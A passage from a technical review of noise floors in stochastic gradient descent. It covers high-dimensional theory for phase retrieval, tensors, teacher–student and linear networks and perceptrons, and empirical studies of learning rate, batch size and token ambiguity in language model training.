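The residual variance goes to c regardless of λ, because every sample brings a fresh noise matrix. The equation for m fixes the total squared length at λ, of which the noise takes up c. What remains for the signal is

m² = λ − c.

At the population optimum, m equals √λ in these units. The cosine alignment is √(1 − c/λ). With c = 1, the alignment is 0.71 at a signal strength of λ = 2 and 0.41 at λ = 1.2. At this c, if λ is 1 or less, the nonzero solution disappears and the weights retain no signal, although noiseless gradient descent would find v at any positive λ.

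Ben Arous and colleagues simulated both sides of this threshold with d = 1,500, c = 1 and 15,000 steps from random starts. At λ = 0.8, the signal component m fluctuated around zero. At λ = 1.2, noise and drift carried it away from zero toward the predicted stable points at m = ±0.45. The predicted standard deviation of m at λ = 0.8 is 0.058 (own calculation), so a single nonzero reading does not show that SGD has found the signal.

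The threshold depends on the algorithm as well as the data. Averaging N samples reduces the noise in each entry by a factor of √N. The leading eigenvector of the symmetrised average then detects signals down to a strength proportional to √(d/N), which goes to zero as data accumulate. SGD with a fixed c misses every signal below λ = c, however long it runs (own calculation). With c = 0.1 instead of 1, it would detect a signal at λ = 0.8 and reach an alignment of 0.94, but its steps would be ten times smaller.

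#### When a good start is not enough

If the matrix is replaced by a tensor, an array with three or more dimensions, the weights can lose the signal even when they start with some of it. Ben Arous and colleagues find that, for large enough λ, there are two fixed points with positive signal. The larger is stable, and the smaller is an unstable barrier. For a tensor of order 3 with c = 1 and λ = 4, they lie at m = 1 and m = 0.30. Once r² has settled at 1, m rises if it is at 0.35 but falls towards 0 if it is at 0.25 (own calculation).

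Noiseless gradient descent has no such barrier when it starts with a positive signal and no residual variance. The barrier arises because the gain from the signal grows like m², while the pull toward shorter weights grows like m times a constant set by r². When the signal is small, the pull is stronger than the gain. The barrier falls to zero as c does, so smaller steps allow learning from weaker starting signals.

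### Starting without a signal

In practice, the weights usually start at random, and a random vector in d dimensions has an alignment of only about 1/√d with w*, which goes to zero as d grows. For phase retrieval, m = 0 is a fixed point of the deterministic equations, so under these equations a signal that starts at zero stays there. In finite dimension, the outcome depends on whether the small initial signal grows.

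Near m = 0, the learned signal m grows or shrinks at the rate 6γ(1 − r²), where γ is the step constant. The residual variance r² settles at a level that does not depend on m. At σ² = 1 and γ = 0.1, r² settles at 0.49 and the signal grows at a rate of 0.31 per d samples. At γ = 0.02, the rate is 0.077. For d = 10,000, growing from 1/√d to order 1 takes about 15d samples at γ = 0.1 and 60d at γ = 0.02, if r² starts at its settled level. Raising γ beyond about 0.13 slows the growth because the rising residual variance outweighs the larger steps (own calculation). The γ that makes the signal grow fastest leaves a noise floor of about 0.6, compared with 0.023 at γ = 0.02.

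If r² settles above 1, the signal shrinks instead. Rangriz shows that this happens only when σ² exceeds 4, and only in a narrow range of step constants, which runs from 0.095 to 0.0985 at σ² = 9. In this range, the weights stay bounded but random fluctuations in m always decay, so SGD does not find the signal. With step constants above the range, the corrector exceeds the pull toward shorter weights at every weight length, and r² grows without bound.

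Even below that upper limit, the starting length matters. Rangriz finds a second, unstable solution for r², and weights that start above it diverge. At σ² = 1, this solution is r² = 1.91 for γ = 0.1 but only 1.07 for γ = 0.15. Starting weights with independent entries of variance 1/d have r² close to 1, so at γ = 0.15 they start only slightly below the unstable solution (own calculation).

Arnaboldi and colleagues calculated the leading random corrections to the time SGD takes to escape the flat region around m = 0 in phase retrieval, and found that they do not shorten it. The deterministic equation, started from the small random alignment, already predicts this time well. With the length of the weights held at 1, early growth is fastest at γ = 1/(12 + σ²), half the threshold at which the signal disappears (own calculation).

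#### The information exponent

The number of samples SGD needs from a random start depends on the shape of the expected loss around m = 0. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defines the information exponent as the lowest positive power of m in the expansion of this loss around m = 0, with the length of the weights fixed. If the exponent is 1, as in linear regression, the slope at m = 0 is nonzero and SGD needs on the order of d samples. If it is 2, as in phase retrieval, the slope is proportional to m, and growth from 1/√d takes on the order of d log d samples. For an exponent k of 3 or more, SGD needs about d^(k−1) samples, up to logarithmic factors.

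For exponents of 2 or more, SGD uses nearly all of its samples to reach weak alignment with the signal. The later rise to high alignment takes only on the order of d samples, a vanishing fraction of the total. A long plateau therefore does not show that the run has reached its noise floor.

In their recovery theorem, m goes to 1, leaving no gap. This does not contradict the calculation for phase retrieval, because the theorem requires the step constant to go to zero as d grows. Rangriz proves that, at a fixed step constant and an exponent of 3 or more, the drift always pulls the small initial signal back toward zero once r² has reached a fixed point. At an exponent of 2, the drift can push the signal either toward zero or away from it, which is why phase retrieval succeeds at most settings.

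### Beyond Gaussian inputs and two statistics

The calculations use Gaussian inputs because the joint distribution of ⟨w, x⟩ and ⟨w*, x⟩ then depends only on m and r². Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, show that the same equations hold for other inputs with independent coordinates, mean 0, variance 1 and enough finite moments. The starting weights and w* must be spread over many coordinates, with no entry much larger than 1/√d, so that each projection is a sum of many small independent terms and is nearly Gaussian. Most of the proof shows that the weights stay spread out during training.

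Their counterexample for weights concentrated on a few coordinates also comes from phase retrieval. If every input coordinate is +1 or −1 and w has a single nonzero entry, ⟨w, x⟩² is the same for every sample. With Gaussian inputs it varies widely, even though m and r² are the same in both cases (own calculation).

The input distribution affects the early search for the signal more than it affects the later noise floor. For a function with information exponent 2 and inputs with a nonzero third moment, Gheissari and Jagannath show that the projections' deviation from Gaussian adds a drift of order 1/√d. This drift has no effect on a signal of order 1, but the signal at a random start is itself of order 1/√d, so the drift changes its random path even in the limit.

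Correlated inputs are harder to analyze. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) studies phase retrieval with a covariance matrix Q whose eigenvalues decay like i^(−a), with a > 1. The expected loss still depends on only two numbers, wᵀQw and wᵀQw*. But their rates of change involve quantities containing Q², whose own rates of change involve Q³, and so on, so no finite set of equations is complete. The same problem arises in linear regression with correlated inputs.

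They study gradient descent without noise, so their results describe the speed of learning, not the noise floor. With a steeper spectrum, the weights start learning the signal sooner because a few directions dominate the loss. The loss then falls more slowly than with uncorrelated inputs, and the weights in the flattest directions are the last to improve. For a = 2, their bound on the time to bring both statistics within ε of their final values grows as ε^(−4), up to a logarithmic factor.

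Their formula for the gradient nevertheless suggests that the signal shrinks in the same way. Scale w* so that w*ᵀQw* = 1, and suppose that no single direction dominates, so that the two statistics barely fluctuate at the floor. The average weights are then m·w*, with

m² = 1 − tr(QS),

where S is the covariance of the weights (own calculation). The residual variance counts in proportion to how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. This is a heuristic argument, and it does not give the size of tr(QS).

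Finally, the theorems hold as d goes to infinity over a fixed time interval, and the fixed points describe the behavior when that interval is then made long. The order of these limits matters for phase retrieval in a finite dimension, because Gaussian inputs are unbounded and the gradient grows like the cube of the weights. A sufficiently extreme run of samples can push the weights past the barrier, after which they diverge, and given unlimited time this eventually happens. The values in the table therefore describe a plateau whose expected lifetime grows quickly with d, not a true stationary distribution (own calculation).

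## Noise floors in networks with several layers or hidden units

The models so far have a single weight vector. In a neural network each hidden unit has its own, and in a deep network the output depends on products of weights from different layers. Gradient noise still builds up in directions that carry no signal, but the noise floor also depends on the number of units and layers. Because of the products of weights, noise can shrink the signal even if the output is linear in the input.

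### Learning from a teacher network

In the teacher–student setup, a teacher network with k hidden units can generate the targets for a student network with p hidden units. Student unit i computes φ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), where φ is a nonlinear activation function, and the student sums the outputs of its units. The teacher does the same with its own vectors w*ᵣ. Only the student's vectors wᵢ change during training.

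For Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on the inner products among the student and teacher vectors. The overlap matrix M contains the student-teacher products, Q the student-student products, and P the teacher-teacher products. With one unit on each side and a teacher vector of length 1, M is the signal component m, Q is m² + r², and P is 1.

In 1995, Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, used equations for these overlaps to study networks with the S-shaped activation φ(a) = erf(a/√2). Let e be the target minus the student's output, and let δᵢ = e·φ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩). With learning rate γ/d and d samples per unit of time, the equations are

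dMᵢᵣ/dt = γ E[δᵢ⟨w*ᵣ, x⟩],
dQᵢⱼ/dt = γ E[δᵢ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + δⱼ⟨wᵢ, x⟩] + γ² E[δᵢδⱼ].

The γ² term is the noise correction from the previous section, now with an entry for each pair of units. It contains e², so it vanishes if the student fits every target exactly. Saad and Solla studied training without label noise. They found that when the student has as many units as its teacher, the loss falls exponentially to zero as long as γ stays below a limit. Their large-p approximation of this limit simplifies to √3π/p, or about 5.4/p (own calculation). Above the limit, the perfect solution is unstable, so SGD cannot settle on it.

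A student with fewer units than the teacher has a noise floor even without label noise. SGD keeps updating the weights in response to errors that the student cannot remove, and these updates disturb the weights much as label noise would. A fixed learning rate γ then adds an excess loss that, for small γ, is proportional to both γ and the number of missing units.

#### Label noise and width

With label noise, the γ² term stays positive at the perfect solution. For small steps, the earlier rule that the excess loss equals η tr(C)/4 gives a floor of

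γpσ²/(2√3π) ≈ 0.092·γpσ²

for a student that matches its teacher. With many units and weak label noise, including the multiplicative noise changes this to

σ²γp / (2(√3π − γp)),

which diverges at Saad and Solla's limit. With ten units, the floor is 0.11σ² at γ = 0.1 and 1.4σ² at γ = 0.4 (own calculation).

Here the floor rises with width, because every additional unit adds noisy weights. In *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) find that the floor falls with width, because their network averages its units instead of adding them up. Averaging divides each unit's gradient by p, and the noise term in the equation for Q then has a factor of γ/p. For a fixed teacher that the student can copy exactly, the small-step floor becomes 0.092·γσ²/p (own calculation). One unit of time in their equations takes pd/γ samples, so widening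 the network at fixed γ is similar to lowering the learning rate, in that it reduces the noise but learning needs more data.

Arnaboldi and colleagues note that the noise term can keep the loss at a finite level where noiseless gradient flow would learn the target perfectly. Using an earlier error bound, they show that the overlap equations describe SGD whenever γ/(pd) is small, so a small learning rate can replace a high dimension. The bound assumes bounded weights and a bounded, smooth activation. Because it grows exponentially with time, it supports the equations' description of the approach to the floor better than their description of the floor itself. They also note that a precise account near the global minimum is hard because the loss is not convex.

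#### A plateau that is not the floor

Early in training, all the student units learn the same mixture of teacher units, and the loss hardly changes until they specialise. Saad and Solla calculate a plateau loss of 0.0203 for three student and three teacher units at small γ. By their formula, noise raises this loss by about 0.81r² if it gives each student vector an orthogonal part of squared length r².

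Lowering γ removes this addition but makes the plateau longer. With three units, the differences between them grow by a factor of e every 22d/γ samples, or about 217d samples at γ = 0.1 (own calculation). Most of the loss on the plateau comes from units that have not yet specialised rather than from noise.

### Weights that are products of parameters

Suppose a model has one effective weight w = uv, and SGD trains the two factors separately. The target is y = w*x + z, with w* > 0, E[x²] = 1 and label noise z. Let G = (w − w*)x² − zx be the slope of the sample's loss with respect to w. One step changes u to u − ηGv and v to v − ηGu, so the product becomes

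w_new = w − ηG(u² + v²) + η²G²w.

The middle term is an ordinary gradient step, with the learning rate multiplied by u² + v². The last term appears because both factors move at once. G² is never negative, so this term does not average to zero, even when the noise in each factor does.

The same noise slowly brings the factors u and v closer in magnitude. Each step multiplies the difference u² − v² by 1 − η²G², so near the optimum it shrinks by a factor of e in about 1/(η²σ²) steps, whereas noiseless gradient flow would preserve it. Factors of similar magnitude also fluctuate less. For small steps the floor is ησ²(u² + v²)/4, which is about eight times as high for factors of 4 and ¼ as for two factors of 1, although both pairs have the product 1 (own calculation).

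Once u = v, each step multiplies u by 1 − ηG. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves a number 1% smaller, so for u to stay in place on average, the gradient must push it up a little. More exactly, the average of ln(1− ηG), which is close to −ηG − ½η²G², has to be zero. This gives

E[w] ≈ w* − ½ησ².

The average effective weight is therefore too small. If w* is less than about ½ησ², no positive average satisfies the condition, and the pair decays to zero (own calculation).

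#### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network has one such pair for every input coordinate. Its output is linear in x, but its loss is not quadratic in the parameters. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* divides the output by √d and uses a learning rate of γ, so the effective weights move as they would in a linear model with a learning rate of (u² + v²)γ/d. As d grows with γ fixed, the loss of SGD approaches a deterministic curve. Computing this curve requires a partial integro-differential equation, not just two numbers, because the pairs move at different speeds. The proof assumes independent Gaussian input coordinates and weights that stay bounded.

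As in linear regression, the variance of the gradient noise is proportional to the current loss, so both can vanish when there is no label noise. The paper proves that the loss in the limiting process falls exponentially to zero with high probability when the coordinates have equal variance, every entry of the target is 1, and γ is below a fixed constant. The simulations, many of them with d = 1,000, followed the predictions even at step sizes too large for convergence. An older diffusion model, justified only for vanishing learning rates, became less accurate as γ grew.

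Adding label noise to the limiting equations produces a floor and also shrinks the signal. For the same all-ones target and pairs with u = v, let s² be σ² plus twice the excess loss. The stationary solution is

m = 1 − ½γs², r² = γs²m.

The table gives the values for σ² = 1. Since u² + v² = 2 at the optimum, the fair comparison is with a linear model whose step constant is 2γ (own calculation).

| γ | m | r² | Excess loss | Excess loss of a linear model at 2γ |
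|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.990 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.945 | 0.105 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.485 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The linear model keeps m = 1 throughout. The product network loses signal, but its total error is no higher, because smaller weights fluctuate less. At γ = 2/(1 + σ²), which is 1 in this example, every pair decays to zero, so the signal disappears.

If the entries of the target differ, the learned weight for each one shrinks by the same absolute amount, and the weights for entries smaller than that amount go to zero. This fits the preference for sparse solutions that earlier studies of diagonal linear networks reported. The stationary bias can therefore be useful when the true weights are sparse, since it removes small coefficients and the noise they would otherwise carry (own calculation).

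### Deeper products

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) study how such a network learns a teacher matrix. They split the teacher into modes, the independent input–output directions of its singular value decomposition. Each mode has a target strength s, and the network's strength a in that mode grows toward s.

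They assume that the layers are balanced, as the two factors are when u = v, and that the student's modes line up with the teacher's. In their continuous-time model of SGD, noise then spreads the strength of a mode at the rate

(η/B) · L² · (2(s − a)² + σ²) · a^(4(L−1)/L).

Without label noise, this rate is zero once a = s, so a learned mode stops diffusing. It is also zero at a = 0, because the other layers multiply any change in one layer by zero. The rate peaks at a = s/2 with two layers and at a = 0.6s with four (own calculation).

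With label noise, a learned mode keeps fluctuating, with variance

ηLσ² · s^(2(L−1)/L) / (2B)

for small η. At s = 1 the variance is proportional to the number of layers, so four layers give four times the variance of a single layer. Corlouer and colleagues place the centre of the fluctuations slightly above s, at the point where the average drift is zero. This is not the stationary mean. The pull toward s is stronger above s than below it, and with two layers and B = 1 this lowers the mean to about s − ½ησ², as in the calculation with two factors (own calculation).

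In the experiments, the final strength of the first mode was sharply concentrated at its target when the labels were exact, but spread into a roughly Gaussian distribution when the label noise had variance 0.1. The diffusion still peaked before the network learned each mode, although the layers were not perfectly balanced or aligned. The experiments support the predicted pattern of noise better than the predicted training time. In one comparison, SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while the simulated diffusion took 30.

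### Where the weight fluctuations are largest

Many theories of SGD assume that the gradient noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024) report in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* that this assumption holds for a single-layer network with many more samples than weights. Each weight then has the same variance, as in online SGD with small steps. However, they trained on finite datasets, and the assumption failed when there were only slightly more samples than weights.

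Each sample contributes to the noise in proportion to its squared residual, the error that remains after the best fit. The residuals average out over many samples, giving the noise the same shape as the input covariance. When there are few samples, some have much larger residuals than others, and the directions of their inputs receive more noise. In a network with 100 weights, the measured noise covariance followed the prediction that accounts for individual residuals and differed clearly from the Hessian.

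The departure also makes the weights tend to circulate around the minimum instead of fluctuating symmetrically back and forth, so the noise and curvature in each direction do not fully determine the variance. Gross and colleagues find that ignoring the circulation is reasonable from about twice as many samples as weights, but that the variances become nearly equal only at about a hundred times as many. This source of unevenness disappears in a stream, where the number of samples has no limit.

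A second layer brings in another source, which does not disappear. For a network with one output, let D₂ be the squared length of the second-layer weight vector and D₁ the squared strength of the first layer in a given hidden direction. The second-layer weights then fluctuate in that direction with variance

(ησ²/2B) · D₁/(D₁ + D₂).

The strength of the first layer also sets the curvature of the loss for the second-layer weights. These weights therefore fluctuate most in the steepest directions, whereas with equal noise in every direction they would fluctuate least there. Simulations confirmed this for the second layer but showed no such relation for the first.

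For example, when the factors are 4 and ¼, a change in the small factor moves the product sixteen times as far as an equal change in the large one. The small factor therefore receives nearly all the gradient noise and accounts for 99.6% of the combined weight variance (own calculation).

Gross and colleagues also saw the fluctuations of individual weights slowly decrease after the loss had levelled off, most clearly with small batches. Their theory does not explain this decrease because it holds the average weights fixed. The gradual evening-out of factors would produce such a decrease, and this process is faster with small batches because it depends on the squared noise (own calculation).

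### A perceptron whose signal keeps growing

In classification, the weights need not have a finite optimum. In *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, Sclocchi and Wyart (2023) study a perceptron (a linear classifier) on data labeled by the sign of one input coordinate. They use the hinge loss, which is zero for a sample once the output has the correct sign and a magnitude above a margin κ. There is no label noise, so larger weights in the right direction can always fit more samples.

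The hinge gradient does not grow with the size of the error for samples that still have a positive loss. The pull on the orthogonal weights is therefore constant, while the outward push from noise is proportional to (γ/B)/r. The two balance when r is proportional to γ/B, so halving γ quarters r². In regression with small steps, r² itself is proportional to γ/B, so halving γ only halves r².

As training fits more samples, the pull and the noise weaken by the same factor, which leaves r where it is. The informative weight m continues to grow. After n samples,

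m ∝ (γ/B) · (n/d)^(1/(3+χ)),

where χ describes how rare inputs are near the decision boundary. For Gaussian inputs χ is 0, and higher values mean fewer inputs near the boundary. The ratio m/r depends only on n/d, so in this regime a higher learning rate makes the weights longer without changing their direction (own calculation). The cosine alignment approaches 1 even though r² never shrinks. The classification error has no floor either, but falls slowly. With Gaussian inputs it takes a thousand times more data to reduce the error by a factor of ten.

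With a finite training set of P samples, this growth ends when the perceptron fits them all. Noise then leads to a larger final signal, because m has to outweigh the orthogonal weights on every sample. Sclocchi and Wyart distinguish three regimes:

- With small batches and γ/B well above a threshold proportional to κ, noise determines the orthogonal weights. The final weight length is proportional to (γ/B)·P^(1/(1+χ)).
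- With γ/B below that threshold, the margin determines how long the weights must be, and SGD behaves like gradient descent without noise.
- With batches larger than about P^(1/(1+χ)) and a learning rate raised in proportion, the first step is already longer than the weights would become under noise. The final length then depends on the learning rate alone.

They call the boundary between the first and third regimes a critical batch size. At this batch size, γ/B stops determining the solution. It is different from the batch size at which further increases stop reducing the number of training steps.

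They found similar regimes in deep networks trained on finite image datasets, measuring the signal by the average product of output and correct label. For a fully connected network that separated even from odd handwritten digits, the critical batch size grew roughly as P^0.2 with a small margin and as P^0.4 with a large one. The link to test error was less consistent. In a convolutional network trained with a large margin to tell animals from other objects, most of the effect of learning rate and batch size on test error disappeared when training stopped early.

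## What experiments show about learning rate and batch size

For small steps, the noise floor is η tr(C)/4. With batches of B samples, the noise covariance C is Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of a single sample's gradient. The prediction to test is therefore

excess loss ≈ ¼ · (η/B) · tr Σ.

If tr Σ stays the same, halving the learning rate should lower the floor as much as doubling the batch size. This is easy to check in a simulated regression, because the lowest reachable loss is known to be ½σ². Nobody knows the lowest reachable loss of a language model on real text, so experimenters have to infer the floor from differences between runs.

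### Measuring a floor without knowing the optimum

One method is to train several runs that differ only in learning rate or batch size and compare their losses at equal gradient flow time τ, the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. Comparing them at equal step counts would be misleading, because a run with a higher learning rate has moved further after the same number of steps. If the steps are small, two runs that start from the same weights would also have the same weights at equal τ without noise, so a difference in loss at equal τ comes from noise.

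The other method is to decay the learning rate to zero and record the drop in loss. The decay has to be gradual, because setting the rate to zero at once would freeze the weights with their accumulated noise. During a slow decay, the gradient keeps pulling the weights toward the optimum while adding less and less new noise. Ordinary learning also lowers the loss during the decay, so its effect has to be subtracted. A linear decay over 1,000 steps covers as much gradient flow time as 500 steps at the full rate, so its final loss should be compared with that of a constant-rate run 500 steps after the decay began (own calculation).

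Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, derive what this comparison should show. For a quadratic loss with curvature matrix H, and with a learning rate and noise level that change slowly,

L(τ) ≈ F(τ) + ¼ · η(τ) · tr[C(1 − e^(−2Hτ))],

where F is the loss of noiseless training. The exponential accounts for directions that are too flat to have reached their final variance. A direction with curvature h and hτ = 0.5, for instance, contributes 63% of its eventual share (own calculation). Late in training they drop this factor, which leaves one quarter of the learning rate times the noise trace. Decaying the rate to zero should lower the loss by that amount.

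### Testing the loss-drop formula

Adam, the optimizer usually used to train language models, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. The derivation still works if the noise is rescaled by the same divisors, which form a diagonal matrix P. The trace in the formula then becomes tr(P⁻¹C), the preconditioned noise trace.

Qiu and colleagues tested the formula on small transformers that predict CIFAR-5M images pixel by pixel. They used reference runs at a constant learning rate to predict the loss curves of runs with the same peak rate but different schedules. They predicted each loss by adding the product of α, the change in learning rate and the measured noise trace to the reference loss at equal τ. A single value, α = 0.21, gave a close match across schedules, model sizes and training lengths; the theoretical value is 0.25.

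Because α was fitted, the experiment mainly tests whether the loss drop is proportional to the noise trace. It tests only the learning-rate half of the prediction because the batch size did not vary. The formula omits the change in the noise level itself, which was 3 to 10 times smaller than the main term. If this omitted term has the opposite sign, including it would lower the coefficient from 0.25 to between 0.17 and 0.23 (own calculation). However, in a regression task with simpler networks, including it could make the fit worse, a result the paper calls puzzling.

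On CIFAR-5M, the noise trace at any given fraction of the training run was proportional to the reducible loss alone, with nearly the same factor for every model size. In the regression theory, the trace is instead proportional to the whole loss, including label noise. The paper does not explain this difference.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*, repeated the test on a language model with 164 million parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens (word pieces) with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They used the loss and noise trace of a constant-rate run to predict the loss after the learning rate decays to zero, with the coefficient fixed at one quarter, and reported agreement. Their error measure makes errors in the predicted drop look small, because it divides them by the total loss. If the loss is 2 and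 the drop is 0.15, a 20% error in the drop counts as only 1.5% (own calculation).

Their other results allow a stricter check. In long runs with batches of 512 sequences, the loss curves depended on the product of learning rate η and weight decay λ, and hardly on either one alone. Li and colleagues fitted the loss that each constant-rate run was approaching as

1.96 + 9.26 · (ηλ)^0.46,

and separately fitted the noise level, (η/B) tr(P⁻¹Σ), as 15.7 · (ηλ)^0.36. The second term of the loss formula estimates the noise floor by comparing runs, and a quarter of the noise level predicts it from gradients. The table compares them (own calculation).

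| ηλ | Floor estimated from losses | One quarter of the noise level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000125 | 0.051 | 0.070 |
| 0.0001 | 0.133 | 0.147 |
| 0.0008 | 0.347 | 0.309 |

The sizes agree to within 11% in the lower two rows and differ by more than a third in the top row. The floor estimated from losses rises faster with ηλ than the noise level does, so the formula predicts the magnitude but not the exact trend. Some of the mismatch may come from weight decay, which pulls the weights away from the optimum even without noise.

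Weight decay explains most of the gap between the measured exponent of 0.46 and the exponent of 1 expected if the floor is proportional to the learning rate. With weight decay λ, the length of the weights settles at a value proportional to √(η/λ), so a step of size η changes them by a relative amount proportional to √(ηλ). As a function of this relative step size, the floor grows with an exponent of 0.92, close to the predicted 1 (own calculation).

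### Predicting loss across batch sizes

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Chinchilla, the best-known one, has no term for batch size, so it predicts the same loss for a noisy run with small batches as for a less noisy run with large ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) adds a term for this noise.

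They start from the noisy quadratic model that Guodong Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, which describes training as SGD on a quadratic loss whose n-th direction has curvature 1/n and noise variance 1/(nB). That model qualitatively reproduced how neural networks respond to larger batches. The new system uses separate power laws for the initial error, the curvature and the noise, with exponents fitted to real training runs. A model with N parameters trains only the N steepest directions. The loss then has four parts: the error no model can remove, the error in the untrained directions, the error training has not yet removed, and the accumulated noise. In a long run with small steps, the noise part approaches a floor proportional to η/B, as in the one-weight formula (own calculation).

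They fitted the system to small transformers and tested it on runs with more compute. When batch size varied, at up to 16 times the compute of the largest fitted run, the system's root-mean-square error was about 6%, against 17% for Chinchilla. When model size varied, at up to about 1,000 times the compute, the errors were about 5% and 10% (own calculation from their mean squared errors). The system fitted its training data less closely than Chinchilla did, so its advantage does not come from overfitting.

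A formula that ignores batch size is a weak baseline for predictions across batch sizes. On a second set of models, trained on a different dataset, the main error measure, which gives less weight to large errors, also improved only slightly, from 8.7 to 8.2.

The basic system also fails for small batches. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which make the output insensitive to the length of the weights, so longer weights need larger steps to change the output by the same amount. Gradient noise lengthens the weights, which reduces the noise's effect. Li and Maddison correct for this by dividing the learning rate by the squared length of the weights, which restores the fit. Even then, changing the initial learning rate affects the system's predictions more than it affects real models. Li and Maddison leave open whether the system can predict how learning rate and batch size interact.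 Its success therefore supports a noise term that shrinks with batch size but does not test the ratio η/B.

The fitted exponents suggest that steep directions receive a much larger share of the noise in models trained with Adam than in linear regression. In linear regression, label noise falls off at the same rate as the curvature. For the models trained with Adam, the fitted curvature falls as n^(−0.59) and the noise as n^(−1.5). If the noise also fell as n^(−0.59), a model with ten times as many parameters would have a floor about 2.6 times as high, but with the fitted exponent the floor barely depends on size (own calculation). This evidence is indirect, because Li and Maddison inferred the exponents from losses and did not measure gradients.

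### When several next tokens are correct

In language modelling, much of the label noise comes from the text itself. Many words can follow "the cat sat on the", but each training example contains only one of them. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) calculate the resulting floor for a context with k equally likely next tokens.

Their model has one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities p̂. Each time the context appears, the data supply one token y, and SGD changes the logit of token j by

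η(1 − p̂ⱼ) if j = y, and by −ηp̂ⱼ otherwise.

The observed token gains and the others lose, so the k correct logits scatter around their mean even though their ideal values are equal. Let V be the variance of this scatter, and measure time as η times the number of appearances. Once nearly all the probability is on correct tokens,

dV/dt = −(2/k)V + η(k − 1)/k²,

and V settles at η(k − 1)/(2k). The excess loss is half of that:

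noise floor = η(k − 1)/(4k).

The noise floor is one quarter of the learning rate times the noise trace, which here equals (k − 1)/k for k correct tokens. The floor is zero when only one token is correct. At η = 0.1, it is 0.0125 for two correct tokens and approaches 0.025 for many, so having more than two correct tokens can at most double it (own calculation).

The noise floor is only one reason ambiguous contexts are hard to learn. Even without noise, the loss remaining after a long time t is about k/t, so it grows with the number of correct tokens, k. For 32 correct tokens in a large vocabulary and η = 0.1, the noise floor exceeds this loss only after the context has appeared about 13,000 times (own calculation), which may never happen for rare contexts.

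To isolate the noise, Zucchet and colleagues trained a linear output layer on contexts with 1 to 32 correct tokens, once with sampled tokens as the target and once with the full distribution. Late in training, the gap in loss between the two was larger for contexts with more correct tokens, as predicted. Each batch mixed many contexts, which changed the effective learning rate for each one, so the size of the gap doesn't test the formula.

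They then trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on artificial text in which the two previous words determine the distribution of the next. Replacing sampled tokens with the true distribution clearly improved predictions for ambiguous contexts and made almost no difference where the next word was nearly certain, which is the pattern token noise should produce. They also examined OLMo-2 1B, a model trained on natural text, using the larger OLMo-2 13B as a stand-in for the true distribution. Among contexts of similar frequency, the small model's predictions were again worse for the more ambiguous ones. This comparison cannot separate noise from other causes, since ambiguous distributions also take longer to learn and need more model capacity.

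### Measured critical batch sizes

The critical batch size concerns the speed of learning, not the height of the noise floor. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues proposed estimating this size from gradients. If G is the full gradient, the best possible step with a batch of B samples achieves a fraction 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the progress that a noiseless step would make, with

B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG).

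At B = B_noise, a step makes half the maximum progress. Because H requires a lot of computation, practitioners usually measure a simpler ratio, the gradient noise scale tr Σ/‖G‖², which equals B_noise if the curvature is the same in every direction.

The noise scale depends on how the model was trained. In linear regression with uncorrelated inputs and small steps, it equals 2B/η once the loss has reached its floor (own calculation). A lower learning rate brings the weights closer to the optimum, which makes the gradient smaller and the noise scale larger, even on the same data. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this dependence in 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models and diffusion models with up to a billion parameters. In the language models, scaling the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the noise scale nearly tenfold. Runs with a well-tuned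 learning rate followed similar noise-scale curves even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16.

Aach and colleagues also measured the critical batch size directly, as the point where a larger batch reduces efficiency by more than 20%. The noise scale tended to overestimate this size for image classification and underestimate it for language and diffusion models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found a much larger gap, with the noise scale too low by several orders of magnitude. They took checkpoints of the language models OLMo 1B and 7B, continued training each with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch whose loss after 2 billion tokens stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. Over the course of training, this size rose quickly from near zero and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. *Supercharging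 Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) likewise treats the noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate.

Unequal curvature could explain part of such a gap. Suppose two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01 and equal noise variance 1, and the model has already learned the steep one. The remaining gradient, of squared length 0.01, then lies entirely in the flat direction. The simple noise scale is 200, but B_noise is 10,100 (own calculation). B_noise is larger because noise in the steep direction limits the step size, and the simple noise scale gives that noise no extra weight.

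Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size for a whole training run grows with the number of training tokens, D. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their law as 22.91 · D^0.47 tokens, so a hundred times more data makes the critical batch size about nine times larger. Model size has little effect on it, which agrees with the similar curves Merrill and colleagues found for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

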